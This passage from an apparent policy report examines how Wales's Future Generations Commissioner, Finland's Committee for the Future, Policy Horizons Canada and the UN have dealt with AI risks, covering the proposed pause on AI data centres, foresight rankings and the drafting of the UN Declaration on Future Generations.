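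Ministers have set up their own source of advice on AI, separate from the commissioner. Evans (2025), then the economy secretary, announced a Strategic AI Advisory Group in June 2025 to advise on using AI across the public sector. The government looked first to this group even on an environmental question. When a member of the Senedd asked how Wales was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use, the minister answered that the group would help the government understand AI's environmental effects (Senedd, *WQ98006*, 2026).

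### The call to pause data centres

The office's most forceful step on AI concerns data centres. In November 2025 the UK government announced two AI Growth Zones in Wales, areas where it wants companies to build data centres quickly. The northern zone is paired with new nuclear reactors at Wylfa on Anglesey. The southern zone involves Microsoft and Vantage Data Centers, and the Welsh Government's *AI plan for Wales* impact assessment estimates that it could bring £10 billion of investment and thousands of jobs.

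The southern zone could draw more than 1 gigawatt of power by the early 2030s. Senedd Research's briefing *Data centres in Wales* compares this with Wales's total generating capacity in 2024 of 7.9 gigawatts, of which 1 gigawatt is about 13%. The comparison understates the demand, because a data centre runs day and night, while wind and solar farms produce well below their capacity for much of the year. A site that drew 1 gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, as much as three million typical British homes, which is roughly twice the number of homes in Wales.

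Opposition had been growing before Walker acted. In a petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, Friends of the Earth complained that some councils had approved applications without fully considering the effects on people, wildlife and the climate. The group wanted no more data centres until the government had a plan explaining why Wales needed them and how many it could support while meeting its climate and nature targets.

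In November 2026 Walker made a similar request. He called on the Welsh Government to pause the approval of new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards, and to make sure that decisions followed the Act, as Price (2026) reported in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. Two weeks later the countryside charity CPRW backed his call for a pause, which would last until the centres' collective environmental impact could be fully assessed, according to Shipton (2026) in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*.

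Data centres need to be assessed collectively as well as one by one. Suppose ten companies each apply to build a data centre that needs 100 megawatts. Ten planning committees might each reasonably conclude that the local grid and reservoirs can cope with one more large customer. Together they would have approved a gigawatt of demand without anyone deciding whether Wales should supply it. A commissioner who advises all 55 public bodies is well placed to point this out. Future-generations institutions exist to identify such gaps, and doing so here requires no knowledge of how AI models work.

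The case against a pause is mostly economic. Two months earlier, the Labour politician Andy Burnham had said he "won't go as far as a moratorium" on data centres across the UK, because they could be a "magnet" for investment (James, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*, 2026). The UK has treated data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024. The previous Welsh Government's AI plan also welcomed the growth zones as a way to build data centres faster.

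Another argument against a pause is that it could raise total emissions. A company that cannot build a data centre in Wales will probably build it elsewhere, possibly in a country that burns more gas and coal. Industry experts told Senedd Research that data centres belong in the parts of Wales with plenty of wind, hydro or nuclear power. This is a good reason to choose sites carefully, but it does not show that Wales can supply every site companies ask for.

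The Act does not settle the dispute. Its goal of a prosperous Wales describes an "innovative, productive and low carbon society" that recognises the limits of the global environment, so developers can cite its support for innovation and productivity, and objectors can cite its environmental limits. In the answer about water, the minister had used the Act's own vocabulary, saying that continuing developments would show how data centres contribute to "our wellbeing outcomes".

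Walker cannot impose a pause, because the power to approve or refuse data centres belongs to councils and ministers. Ministers had begun to use theirs. In September they ordered Cardiff Council not to approve a data centre on the site of a hospital park-and-ride (Molloy, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*, 2026). In November they took over the decision on a huge data centre in the east of the city, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, 2026). Calling in one application is a much smaller step than pausing all of them, but it suggests that the government is open to persuasion.

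Persuasion has worked for the office before. *Cymru Can* cites the decision to scrap a planned motorway that would have cost more than £1 billion and damaged important habitats. The commissioner had no veto over that road either, and ministers made the decision. Because he may not intervene in individual cases, a national policy on AI was the most he could properly call for.

Walker could make his request more forcefully through a section 20 review. In July 2026 he opened one, Project Ynni, into how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy policy and infrastructure. The review could easily cover data centres, which could soon be among the largest users of electricity in Wales. If he repeated his request as a formal recommendation, ministers would have to follow it or publish their reasons for refusing.

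A pause would do almost nothing to make AI itself safer. Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, and a developer that could not build in Wales would train its models elsewhere. The guidance Walker wants for planners would not necessarily cover what happens inside a data centre, so a carefully sited one with a wind farm next to it could still run a dangerous model.

### Which dangers of AI the office has addressed

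The office has dealt with the effects of AI that Welsh public bodies encounter in their work. The Welsh Government holds at least some of the relevant powers over most of these effects.

| Danger | What the office has done | Who has the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and missing skills | Raised in the 2023 strategy | Wales for training and education, the UK for employment law |
| Unfairness, exclusion and lack of transparency | Called for safeguards in the strategy | Mostly the UK, but Wales for its own public services |
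| Poor use of AI in hospitals and schools | Discussed mainly as an opportunity in the strategy | Wales |
| Damage to the environment from data centres | Called for a pause in 2026 | Wales for planning, the UK for most of the electricity system |
| Misuse of AI for weapons | Not mentioned in the strategy | The UK |
| Loss of control and human extinction | Not mentioned in the strategy | The UK and the countries where developers are based |

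The 2026 briefing to ministers does not mention loss of control or human extinction either. In *Cymru Can*, the office warns of "catastrophic climate change and systems collapse" and notes that one in six species in Wales faces extinction, but it does not connect this kind of danger with AI.

This is probably because of how Walker chose his priorities. His team asked people and organisations across Wales what worried them, and heard about polluted rivers, scarce housing and the cost of living. Worries about AI follow a similar pattern. *AI and Wales* (2025), a briefing by the Learned Society of Wales, reports that only 14% of the Welsh public think AI brings more benefits than risks, but the worries it lists are jobs, disinformation, intellectual property, the digital divide and privacy. A commissioner who builds a strategy from consultation will tend to hear about problems people have already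 experienced rather than existential risks, which by definition nobody has.

The omission is defensible, because Walker has limited staff and hardly any influence over how companies train their models, so he may do more good by working on data centres and digital skills. But the Act makes him a guardian of people not yet born, and nothing would threaten their chance of a decent life more than an existential catastrophe. Speaking about this risk would require little of him, and he already speaks about the world's climate, over which Wales has hardly more influence than over frontier AI.

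### What he could do about a developer outside Wales

Suppose Walker hears that a company in California is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down hospital computer systems, and he wants to protect Wales.

The commissioner could write to the company and offer advice, but it is not a public body, so he could not review it, demand its test results or require an answer. Even if it had a data centre near Cardiff, he would have no right of entry like the one Hungary's ombudsman once had.

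Welsh ministers would have to answer Walker, but they could not regulate the model. The Learned Society notes that AI is a reserved matter, which means that only the UK Parliament can legislate on it. The Senedd could not require developers to test their models before release. Walker could recommend that Welsh ministers press the UK government for such a law, and he could make the case in public. But the Act does not apply to UK ministers, so they would not have to answer him.

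Planning law would not help much either. Planning conditions have to be relevant to planning and to the development in question. If the company wanted to build in Wales, ministers could limit the site's noise or water use, but a condition requiring it to share its safety tests, or governing the behaviour of a model trained in another country, would almost certainly not be relevant enough.

Purchasing is more promising, because Welsh health boards, councils and the government all buy software, and Walker can advise them on their purchasing or review it. He could recommend that they buy an AI system only if the developer publishes its safety test results and promises to report serious incidents. Each body would then have to comply or give reasons. This would put a real condition on frontier developers without a new law. The weakness is that Wales is a small market of just over three million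 people, so a company that disliked the terms could do without Welsh contracts more easily than a Welsh hospital could do without the software.

Walker could do most to limit the damage, because the bodies he advises would have to keep hospitals open, deliver food and look after people if someone used the model for an attack. His office's 2025 report told Public Services Boards, the partnerships of councils, health boards, fire services and others in each area, to assess the local risks of climate change. Only half were doing so before the report, but all of them were by July 2026. He could likewise ask the boards how their areas would manage for a month without hospital records or electronic payments, or in a pandemic worse than Covid-19.

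That would not prevent the attack, but it would make the attack less likely to lead to a catastrophe. It also fits the existing Act, since prevention and long-term thinking are two of the five "ways of working" that public bodies must follow. The boards could not make such plans within days, so Walker would have to ask for them before anyone knew which model would cause the trouble.

### The 2026 review of the Act

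All of this assumes that public bodies listen to the commissioner, and several reviewers have doubted that they listen enough. In 2025 Audit Wales, the public sector auditor, found that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". It saw good examples, but also bodies that gave the Act little or no explicit consideration, especially in the health system. Walker told the BBC, in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, that he was frustrated at the lack of progress.

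The Senedd's Equality and Social Justice Committee reached a similar verdict in March 2026. Its report, *Fit for the Future?*, found that public bodies had been slow to implement the Act and still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking. It also found that few people knew about the Act and that the law lacked the power to hold public bodies to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). The committee wanted the next government to reform the Act before the 2030 election.

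These findings matter for AI because they concern subjects with which the office has far more experience than it has with AI. A health board that gives little attention to the Act when it plans for an ageing population is unlikely to give it more when it buys a chatbot. Still, the response to the 2025 report was respectable. Fifty public bodies replied, and the office counts 22% of the recommendations as adopted and another 30% as accepted. But accepting a recommendation is much easier than carrying it out, and the office is assessing responses to its own advice.

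Plaid Cymru promised in its manifesto to review the Act and to work with the commissioner so that it "delivers meaningful, measurable change". Walker, who had also asked for a review, wants it to include a national conversation about the Wales people want and to prepare for the UN's next set of development goals, due in 2030.

None of these plans would specifically extend the Act to technology. The committee focused on enforcement, Plaid on results, and Walker on public involvement. People could well raise AI in a national conversation, since few in Wales expect it to do more good than harm, but they would most likely raise jobs and privacy again. Walker has already worked on AI without any change to the law, so his mandate is not the main obstacle. He lacks power over companies, and a Welsh review can give him little of it while AI remains a reserved matter.

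Stronger enforcement would still help with purchasing and emergency planning. Public bodies would be more likely to follow a recommendation against buying untested AI systems if they faced a penalty for ignoring it. But stronger enforcement would also expose the Act to the criticisms that Larks and Myers made of Bird's Bill, since vague duties do more damage when someone can enforce them. The Senedd could avoid much of this by imposing a narrow duty, such as requiring each Public Services Board to plan for a short list of extreme emergencies.

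Walker has also tried to change the Senedd, calling in February 2026 for a "Committee for the Future" (Business News Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*, 2026) and publishing a *Senedd Cymru and Future Generations Discussion Paper* in May (2026). Such a committee could take evidence from AI experts, which would make up for some of the expertise his office lacks. But the Senedd cannot legislate on AI, and there is little sign that AI is Walker's main concern. When the new Senedd term began, he urged members to protect people from future crises in "food, energy, nature and public health" (*Wales must think 100 years ahead not 100 days*).

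Ministers could bring extreme AI risks into the system sooner than any of these reforms would. The Act requires them to publish a report on future trends within 12 months of each Welsh general election, so the next is due by May 2027. Walker's office contributes to the report through Hwb Dyfodol. Ministers could include a scenario in which a severe AI incident disrupts hospitals, power and payments across Wales. Public bodies could then use the scenario when they revise their well-being plans, as councils are likely to do in 2027.

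## Parliamentary committees for the future and government foresight units

Finland's Parliament already has the kind of Committee for the Future that Walker wants for the Senedd. One of the committee's main tasks is to assess new technology and its effects on society, so it did not have to interpret an environmental mandate broadly to work on AI. Government foresight units such as Policy Horizons Canada can also study AI. The Finnish committee questioned a language model before most politicians had heard of one, but there is much less evidence that anyone governed AI differently as a result.

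### How the Finnish committee gets its subjects

The Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future seldom handles bills, because they usually go to the committee for their field, such as transport or education. Its main job is to respond to the report on the future that the government gives Parliament every electoral term. That report describes what might happen and contains no draft law to amend. The committee replies with its own report, which proposes resolutions for Parliament to adopt. It also commissions studies on subjects it chooses and gives opinions on matters such as EU foresight.

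The latest round began in 2025, when the government presented four scenarios for 2045. The committee describes its work on them in *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026), the reply it completed in April. It first asked experts how good the scenarios were, then chose seven themes for further hearings: the threats and opportunities of AI, three environmental themes, the Arctic, the changing world order and how officials think about the future. In all, it heard 58 experts, none from a company that builds frontier AI.

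The committee can agree more easily because it does not usually handle bills. Timo Harakka, its vice-chair, told Parliament that the committee had not voted once in 32 years, according to the minutes of the debate on the reply, *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). Unanimity gives the committee's conclusions some weight with every party. It probably also encourages members to leave out anything one party would oppose.

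### Technology assessments since 2013

Since 2013 the committee has had researchers assess 100 new technologies every few years. Open data and big data came first in the original ranking. The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in the committee's reports in 2016, and Finland started its first national AI programme in 2017. By 2018 neural networks and deep learning, the methods behind today's models, were at the top of the ranking.

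In March 2022, the committee published *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues 2022), a book-length survey of AI by 20 authors. It came out eight months before ChatGPT, just before ordinary consumers began using AI.

The latest assessment, *Societal transformations 2026*, came out on the morning of the debate in May 2026. Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues (2026) used AI to help examine how 100 technologies might change 20 areas of society by 2045. They expect worldwide broadband, groups of AI agents that work together, and reliable AI systems to change the economy most.

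These rankings measure how much a technology could change the way people create value, which is a sensible criterion for a small country deciding where to invest. Ville Vähämäki, the member most closely involved, recommended the new ranking to Parliament for that purpose. But an extremely dangerous technology might rank low if it would not transform the economy.

### Questioning a language model

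In April 2021 the Finnish Parliament's Committee for the Future was preparing an opinion on the EU's approach to foresight and wanted to know whether AI could do some of the work of an expert witness. Its staff used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, to set up two characters, Muskie and Saara. According to the parliament's account, *Committee for the Future heard AI probably as the first parliamentary committee* (2021), members asked questions aloud and then by chat, while experts typed them on a shared screen. The members discussed each answer and then asked further questions.

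The committee asked mostly about the UN's development goals, including education, unemployment and the causes of poverty. At the end they discussed whether technologies like GPT-3 were an opportunity or a threat. The committee said it wanted to see how AI handled a difficult problem and was not looking for the best answers.

The session with GPT-3 was weak evidence about poverty, because the model could produce fluent text that was false. It was more useful for showing members what a language model could do, 19 months before ChatGPT made the technology famous. However, a committee cannot learn from a model how its developer tested it or who will be accountable for its mistakes, so a committee that wants to oversee AI would also have to question the company.

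The committee began a project that month on *The status and uses of discursive AI*, which covered deepfakes and AI programs that pose as people on social media. It had also planned to commission a report written entirely by AI. It partly carried out this plan with *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (2025), a 272-page study intended in part to test AI-assisted foresight.

### The 2026 hearings on AI

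For its reply to the government, the committee asked how AI might influence people's thinking and what would happen as autonomous agents became common. Experts told it that convincing fakes were becoming cheaper to make and that large amounts of empty content could make useful information hard to find. They also described "large behavioural models", which predict how groups will react and could help a campaign tailor its messages. Research had found that even a short conversation with a chatbot could persuade some voters to change their candidate, especially if the chatbot was polite.

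The experts said that the safety of AI agents depends on how much independence, memory and access to other systems developers give them. It is also unclear whether the manufacturer, the firm that built the agent into a service, or the user is legally responsible for an agent's decision.

One expert described a possible 2035 in which a few suppliers provide the AI that businesses and public authorities depend on. A faulty update from one supplier could disrupt hundreds of processes in several industries at once. In the same scenario, some systems improve their own code, partly without direct human control, and compete with similar systems built to attack them.

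This scenario comes close to the large-scale accidents and loss of control that worry people who study existential risk. But the committee's AI chapter doesn't mention human extinction, and treats the scenario mainly as a problem of resilience and competitiveness. The chapter also covers young people's jobs. In the United States, early-career employment had fallen by 16% in occupations exposed to AI, but researchers had found no such effect in Finland.

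The experts' criticism of the government's scenarios may matter more for extreme risks than anything they said about AI. They complained that officials had not estimated how likely each development was, or separated probable changes from unlikely ones that would do great damage. The committee agreed that the next scenarios should assess probabilities more systematically. Without such estimates, ministers cannot tell how much of the budget a possible catastrophe deserves.

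### What ministers and other committees did

The committee proposed eight resolutions. In the one on AI, it asks the government to prepare better for the changes AI will bring and, more generally, to cope with uncertainty and continuous crises. The resolution sets no deadline and specifies no ministry, funding or measures, so almost any government could claim to have complied.

Parliament adopted the resolutions on 27 May 2026. Anna Kontula, who chairs the committee, told the chamber that preparing for AI was urgent. The prime minister, Petteri Orpo, did not mention AI, but he supported changing the timing of the reports on the future and thought a law on responsibility towards later generations was at least worth studying.

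Parliament had invited 16 other committees to comment on the government's scenarios, and seven did. Those that discussed AI wrote mostly about productivity, skills and schools. The audit committee reported its experts' view that an AI able to do any intellectual task a person can would have wider effects than electricity had. It then discussed how such a system could make research cheaper.

Krista Mikkonen, a Green member of the Committee for the Future, said in the debate that the committee had asked ministries what they had done about its earlier resolutions, and that some knew nothing about them. The ministries told the committee that they produce plenty of foresight but do not systematically connect it to budgets, which are still based largely on past data. In some ministries, senior officials do not require anyone to use the foresight.

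In a paper on AI policy, the Finnish Government (2025) argued for closer coordination between ministries, citing language models and the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks. It said that new EU and international rules had increased the need for coordination. Those rules are at least as plausible a cause of the government's position as anything the committee wrote.

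The change of timing could help more than the resolution on AI. At present the scenarios arrive well into a government's term. The committee wants them about a year before each election, so that parties can use them in their manifestos and coalition talks. Orpo said he would have found such a paper valuable when forming his government. A commitment in a coalition agreement is more likely to get funding than a parliamentary resolution. But elections normally come every four years, and the committee notes that AI's capabilities change from month to month.

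Another option is a committee only on AI, such as Ireland's. Harakka compared this to setting up a committee on combustion engines during the industrial revolution, arguing that AI is only one of several upheavals that affect each other. His argument has merit for jobs and energy, but a specialised committee could follow the leading developers continuously, while his committee had to cover seven themes in a single reply.

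### Policy Horizons Canada's ranking of disruptions

Policy Horizons Canada is the federal government's foresight unit. For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), its staff used published research, interviews and workshops to list 35 events that could seriously affect Canada. They then surveyed about 500 officials, foresight experts and others, who rated each event's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated when it might happen.

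| Disruption | Overall rank | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact | Expected in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 years |
| Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | Below 10 | 5 years |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Below 10 | 6 years |

Policy Horizons defined "Artificial intelligence runs wild" as AI spreading so fast that society cannot keep up and people do not understand where it is in use. The unit's commentary mentions developers cutting corners as they compete, and rules that come too late to prevent misuse. Although the name suggests loss of control, the survey did not cover it, so the modest rank for impact is little evidence of how respondents would rate that risk.

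A survey like this is also badly suited to existential risk. An event that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact ties with one that scores 2 and 5, whether one adds or multiplies the scores, even if the first is a nuisance and the second kills millions. And because the scale stops at 5, human extinction could score no higher than the collapse of the healthcare system.

Policy Horizons warned that people may consider an event improbable merely because they find it hard to imagine. To correct for this, it named eight disruptions that deserved more attention than the survey gave them. The list included civil war in the United States and world war, but not "homemade bioweapons go viral", although that was among the original 35 disruptions and had missed the top ten on every measure.

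The survey also asked which events would make others more likely. AI running wild was closely linked with five others, including cyberattacks, the breakdown of democracy and rule by billionaires. Policy Horizons warned that the six could reinforce each other in a "perfect storm". This is probably the most useful result for officials, because one department might plan for cyberattacks and another for election interference without either considering that AI could cause both.

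The unit has since published two reports from an AI project involving several departments. *Foresight on AI* (2025) contains ten insights about how the technology may develop and warns that it could outpace decision makers. A second report of the same name (2026) presents four scenarios of a world with more advanced AI.

### What policy followed in Canada

The Canadian government introduced a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems in June 2022, two years before its foresight unit published the ranking. Despite the unit's warning, the bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

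Later that year Canada appointed its first minister for AI, according to the Institute on Governance. In June 2026 the government published a national strategy called AI for All. According to *AI on the Horizon* (2026), Signal49's newsletter on Canadian AI policy, the strategy promises at least $2 billion in new federal money, some of it for a public supercomputer. Its main targets are 250,000 new AI-related jobs and a $200 billion boost to the economy over five years.

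One of the strategy's six pillars is trust, and the government concluded that Canadians "need to trust in its promise", meaning AI's promise. That is different from addressing the survey's top worry, that people will no longer know what is true. In *Think Twice*, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, complains that the technology industry has dominated the debate and the public's concerns have received little attention. The strategy's timing was reasonable, since it came two years after the ranking and four years before respondents expected AI to run wild. But its main targets would make AI spread faster, despite the warning in the ranking that society might not keep up.

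### The summits of committees for the future

Other parliaments have copied Finland's committee, and the committees have met at international summits since 2022. At the first summit, in Finland, the technology analyst Risto Linturi presented a speech written by GPT-3, with pictures by a second AI program and a talking head animated by a third (Linturi 2022, *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration*).

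The second summit, in Montevideo in September 2023, brought together more than 300 parliamentarians, experts and practitioners from 70 parliaments. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide organisation of parliaments, published the outcome document, *Second World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2023* (2023), which is unusually direct about advanced AI. Participants warned that AI could come to act autonomously and solve new problems "beyond human abilities", and noted that many experts thought this possible by 2028.

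They wanted countries to prepare rules for AGI before anyone built it, and they wanted parliaments to help develop a UN convention on AI. They also called for common international standards and for more permanent committees for the future, with adequate resources. Few of the bodies discussed so far have come this close to asking for binding rules on frontier AI.

The third summit, in Santiago in January 2025, was more cautious. In *Third World Summit of the Committees of the Future* (2025), the participants listed AI alongside nanotechnology, genetic modification and quantum computing. They asked for laws on AI that protect human rights, support innovation and limit risks, but did not repeat the earlier calls for AGI rules and a convention. They also added an obligation, absent from Montevideo, for governments to report regularly to parliament on their long-term plans.

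The Inter-Parliamentary Union (2026) has also welcomed the Kuala Lumpur Declaration of November 2025, in which parliamentarians made 13 recommendations on responsible AI. None of these texts binds a parliament or a government. Members who agree to one still have to persuade their colleagues at home, most of whom were not at the summit.

### Comparing warnings with laws

| Warning | Date | Closest law or programme | Date |
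|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish committee studies deepfakes and AI posing as people | April 2021 | EU AI Act, which requires disclosure of both | Proposed April 2021, adopted 2024 |
| Montevideo summit calls for a UN convention on AI | September 2023 | None | |
| Policy Horizons warns that society may not keep up with AI | 2024 | Canada's AI for All strategy | June 2026 |
| Finnish committee hears about risks from agents and dominant suppliers | April 2026 | General resolution on preparing for AI | May 2026 |

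In the first row, the law came three years after the warning, but the committee, though well informed, can hardly have caused it. The European Commission published its draft, which already contained rules on deepfakes and chatbots, in the same month that the committee's project began. Similarly, EU negotiators were already working on rules for the most capable AI when the Montevideo summit asked for them.

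None of the four warnings clearly led to a measure on AI. One reason is that nobody was required to respond. No law obliges Canadian departments to respond to Policy Horizons, which states in a disclaimer that its reports do not necessarily represent the government's views.

Finland's constitution already requires the government to report every year on what it has done about Parliament's decisions, yet some ministries still did not know about the committee's resolutions. Such a duty achieves little if the request is vague. If a resolution had asked the transport and communications ministry to list, by a set date, the public services that depend on a single AI supplier, the ministry would have had to produce the list or admit that it had none.

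Other countries have tried to combine the forecast with the government's response. New Zealand makes its departments write long-term insights briefings themselves, and Lord Bird's Bill would have required the UK's forecasting report to include each department's plans. But officials who must act on a forecast may make it less alarming. It might be better to have an independent body write the forecast and require ministers to respond only to a few specific recommendations.

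### Influence that is hard to trace

Defenders reply that these bodies are meant mainly to educate legislators, and that counting laws misses this. Ville Kaunisto, a conservative MP, said in the Finnish debate that each member has to take the committee's ideas back to their own party. He said he could have opened every conversation he recalled from his political career with a reference to its work. In Canada, Carol Hughes, then a New Democratic Party MP, devoted a newspaper-style column to the disruptions ranking and suggested that it could help guide policy.

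Influence of this kind leaves few records, because people rarely write down where they first heard an idea. A member who questioned GPT-3 in 2021 may have understood the EU's AI rules better when Finland had to take a position on them, but could also have picked up the same ideas from a newspaper or a lobbyist. The argument is plausible, and it would explain why politicians in other countries take such an interest in the Finnish committee.

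This argument could also excuse almost any body with no visible results. Researchers could test the argument by surveying members before and after they serve, or by comparing how they and other MPs handle bills on AI. The number of people who learn from the committee may also be small. Aino-Kaisa Pekonen, an MP from the Left Alliance, remarked that few colleagues had come to the debate in May.

The committee has pressed since 2024 for a law on responsibility towards future generations, and this campaign suggests that its influence is easier to trace when it asks for something specific. Harakka told the debate that all the party groups on the committee were drafting a bill together, and the prime minister replied that the government could begin by studying the idea. The committee has not yet asked for a particular law on AI.

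## The United Nations and the European Union: future generations and AI on separate tracks

When parliamentarians in Montevideo called for a UN convention on AI in 2023, governments at the UN were already discussing AI and future generations in separate talks. The governments adopted texts on the two subjects together in September 2024. Since then, the UN has gained a scientific panel on AI, but no one has been appointed to the proposed post of envoy for future generations. The European Union (EU) similarly divides the work. One member of the European Commission is responsible for fairness between generations, and a separate office regulates the most capable AI models.

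### How the UN divided the subjects

The division goes back to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres. Guterres wrote that humanity had been able to cause its own extinction since the start of the nuclear age, and that technology, climate change and diseases from animals could also bring catastrophic or even existential risks. He proposed a report on global risks every five years and an Emergency Platform, which would automatically bring governments, companies and experts together in any large enough crisis.

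Guterres proposed a declaration of what the living owe future generations and a special envoy to represent everyone expected to be born over the coming century. His predecessor, Ban Ki-moon, had suggested an envoy or high commissioner in 2013, but the only result was better coordination between UN agencies.

Guterres discussed AI in a different part of the report, which was about the internet. He wanted governments to agree on a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared principles for digital technology that could also promote regulation of AI. He suggested seven tracks for a Summit of the Future, including separate ones for digital technology, major risks and future generations. A diplomat who feared that AI might cause human extinction could have raised the risk in any of these three, and the negotiators in each had some reason to leave it to the others.

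### What the Declaration was meant to contain

The Netherlands led the early talks on a declaration, first with Fiji and then with Jamaica, according to *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), a memo from the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. Researchers tried to influence the text before it was final. The most relevant attempt for AI was *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023). Toby Ord, one of the four co-authors, had called in *Future Proof* for a treaty on risks to humanity.

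Almost every policy affects future people, so Hale and colleagues looked for subjects where today's choices last far into the future, make an important difference there, and are under people's collective control. They chose a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. Within technology, they were especially concerned about advanced AI and biotechnology, and they included AI systems "not aligned with human values" among the most worrying existential risks.

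They argue that the UN should be involved because protection against existential risk is a global public good. If one country prevents a catastrophe, every other country benefits without contributing, so each has reason to do too little. They wanted the definition of existential risk to include unlikely events, for the same reason that people wear seat belts on journeys that will almost certainly end safely.

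Hale and colleagues also asked for a "voice" for future generations at the UN, such as a special envoy or high commissioner. This person would publish regular reports on long-term risks, review important UN decisions and point out where they neglected future people. Governments would meet in a forum to compare methods. Hale and colleagues also suggested that experts might assess emerging technologies as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research.

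Guterres took up much of this two months later in the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), which cites an earlier version of their paper. He suggested that governments recognise "an era of existential threats", commit to humanity's continued existence and safeguard future people's interest in the safe development of technology. His envoy would advise and advocate but have no operational role. He also recommended a commission on future generations under the General Assembly, where all member states have a vote.

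In 2021 he had suggested that the Trusteeship Council, a UN body that had finished overseeing the last trust territories in 1994, might speak for future generations. Several delegations had reservations, and he left the idea out of his new proposals.

### What governments kept and what they dropped

World leaders adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) at the Summit of the Future, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future.

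| Subject | Guterres, 2021 and 2023 | Hale and colleagues, January 2023 | Declaration, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a future generation | People not yet born | People not yet born | Generations that do not yet exist |
| Emerging technology | Safe development | One of four main subjects | A general pledge to use the benefits and reduce the risks |
| AI | Left to the Global Digital Compact | An area of special concern | Not mentioned |
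| Existential risk | Recognise the threats and commit to humanity's survival | One of four main subjects | Not mentioned |
| Representative at the UN | Special envoy | Special envoy or high commissioner | Governments "take note" of the proposal |
| Regular meetings | Commission or other standing forum | Forum for sharing experience | One review meeting |

The definition survived unchanged, which keeps future generations distinct from young people alive today. The pledge on technology is broad enough to cover AI. Governments also promised to analyze future risks better and invest more in preparing for global shocks. An envoy who wanted to work on AI could rely on these passages, much as the Welsh commissioner relies on general language about well-being.

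But they are easy to overlook. Hale and colleagues had warned that negotiators would be tempted to write a long list of favourite causes, and had recommended a short text on a few subjects. The Declaration contains ten principles, 13 commitments and nine kinds of action, on matters that include migration, physical education and the return of cultural property. A government can carry out much of it without doing anything about technology.

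The silence about human survival is more surprising, because members of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, had already agreed in a 1997 declaration on future generations that scientific and technological progress should not endanger the preservation of the human species. The leaders who met in 2024 were less explicit, although they had more reason to worry about technology. They accepted the term "existential risks", since the introduction to the Pact refers to rising catastrophic and existential risks, but they did not make preventing such risks a duty to future generations.

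### What the drafts reveal

Three revised United Nations drafts show when some of the changes happened. Existential risk is already missing from the first, *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations*, so negotiators must have dropped it early or never taken it up. The wording on the envoy and on technology changed later, between *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* and *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations*.

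| Version | Special envoy | Review | Reference to the Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First revision | "Encourage" the Secretary-General to appoint one | Options included an annual forum | Yes |
| Second revision | "Request" the Secretary-General to appoint one | Options included a meeting every five years | Yes, marked as unfinished |
| Third revision and final text | "Take note of" the proposal | One meeting in the session that begins in 2028 | No |

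In UN language, "taking note" of something means neither approving nor disapproving of it. Guterres could still go ahead with the post, but he could not tell the states that control the budget that they had requested it. The drafts give no reason for the change, but a likely one is that governments were negotiating by consensus, which let the states least keen on a new post hold out for weaker wording. According to the Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024), diplomats contested every sentence of the Declaration for months.

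The first two drafts linked future generations directly to AI governance: governments would have promised to reduce the risks of new technology "as outlined in the Pact for the Future and the annexed Global Digital Compact". The second draft marked both passages on technology with the word "placeholder", probably because the Compact was still under negotiation. The third draft omitted the reference. Diplomats may simply have wanted to avoid repeating or reopening what they were settling elsewhere.

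The word "safe" also disappeared from the passages on technology. Earlier drafts called for "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy technology", while the final text promotes the "responsible and ethical use" of technology. That is a weaker standard for AI, because a hospital can use a model responsibly without knowing that the model itself is dangerous. The risk of losing control of an AI system depends at least as much on how the developer builds it as on how customers use it.

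In the third draft, governments would also have pledged to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons", but the final version of that pledge mentions only peace and security in general.

The United Nations meeting record shows that Russia's representative proposed an amendment and complained that negotiators had failed to reach the promised consensus. The Assembly still adopted the Pact and both annexes without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024).

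### The missing envoy

A few weeks after the summit, a senior UN official, Guy Ryder, said that Guterres intended to appoint the envoy "in the coming weeks". According to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025, and the proposed budget for 2026 left it out. As of August 2026, Guterres had not appointed anyone.

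UN officials had finished the job description and a budget proposal by July 2025. The UN's official progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the organisation's finances and its reform programme, UN80. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably have to decide whether to revive the idea.

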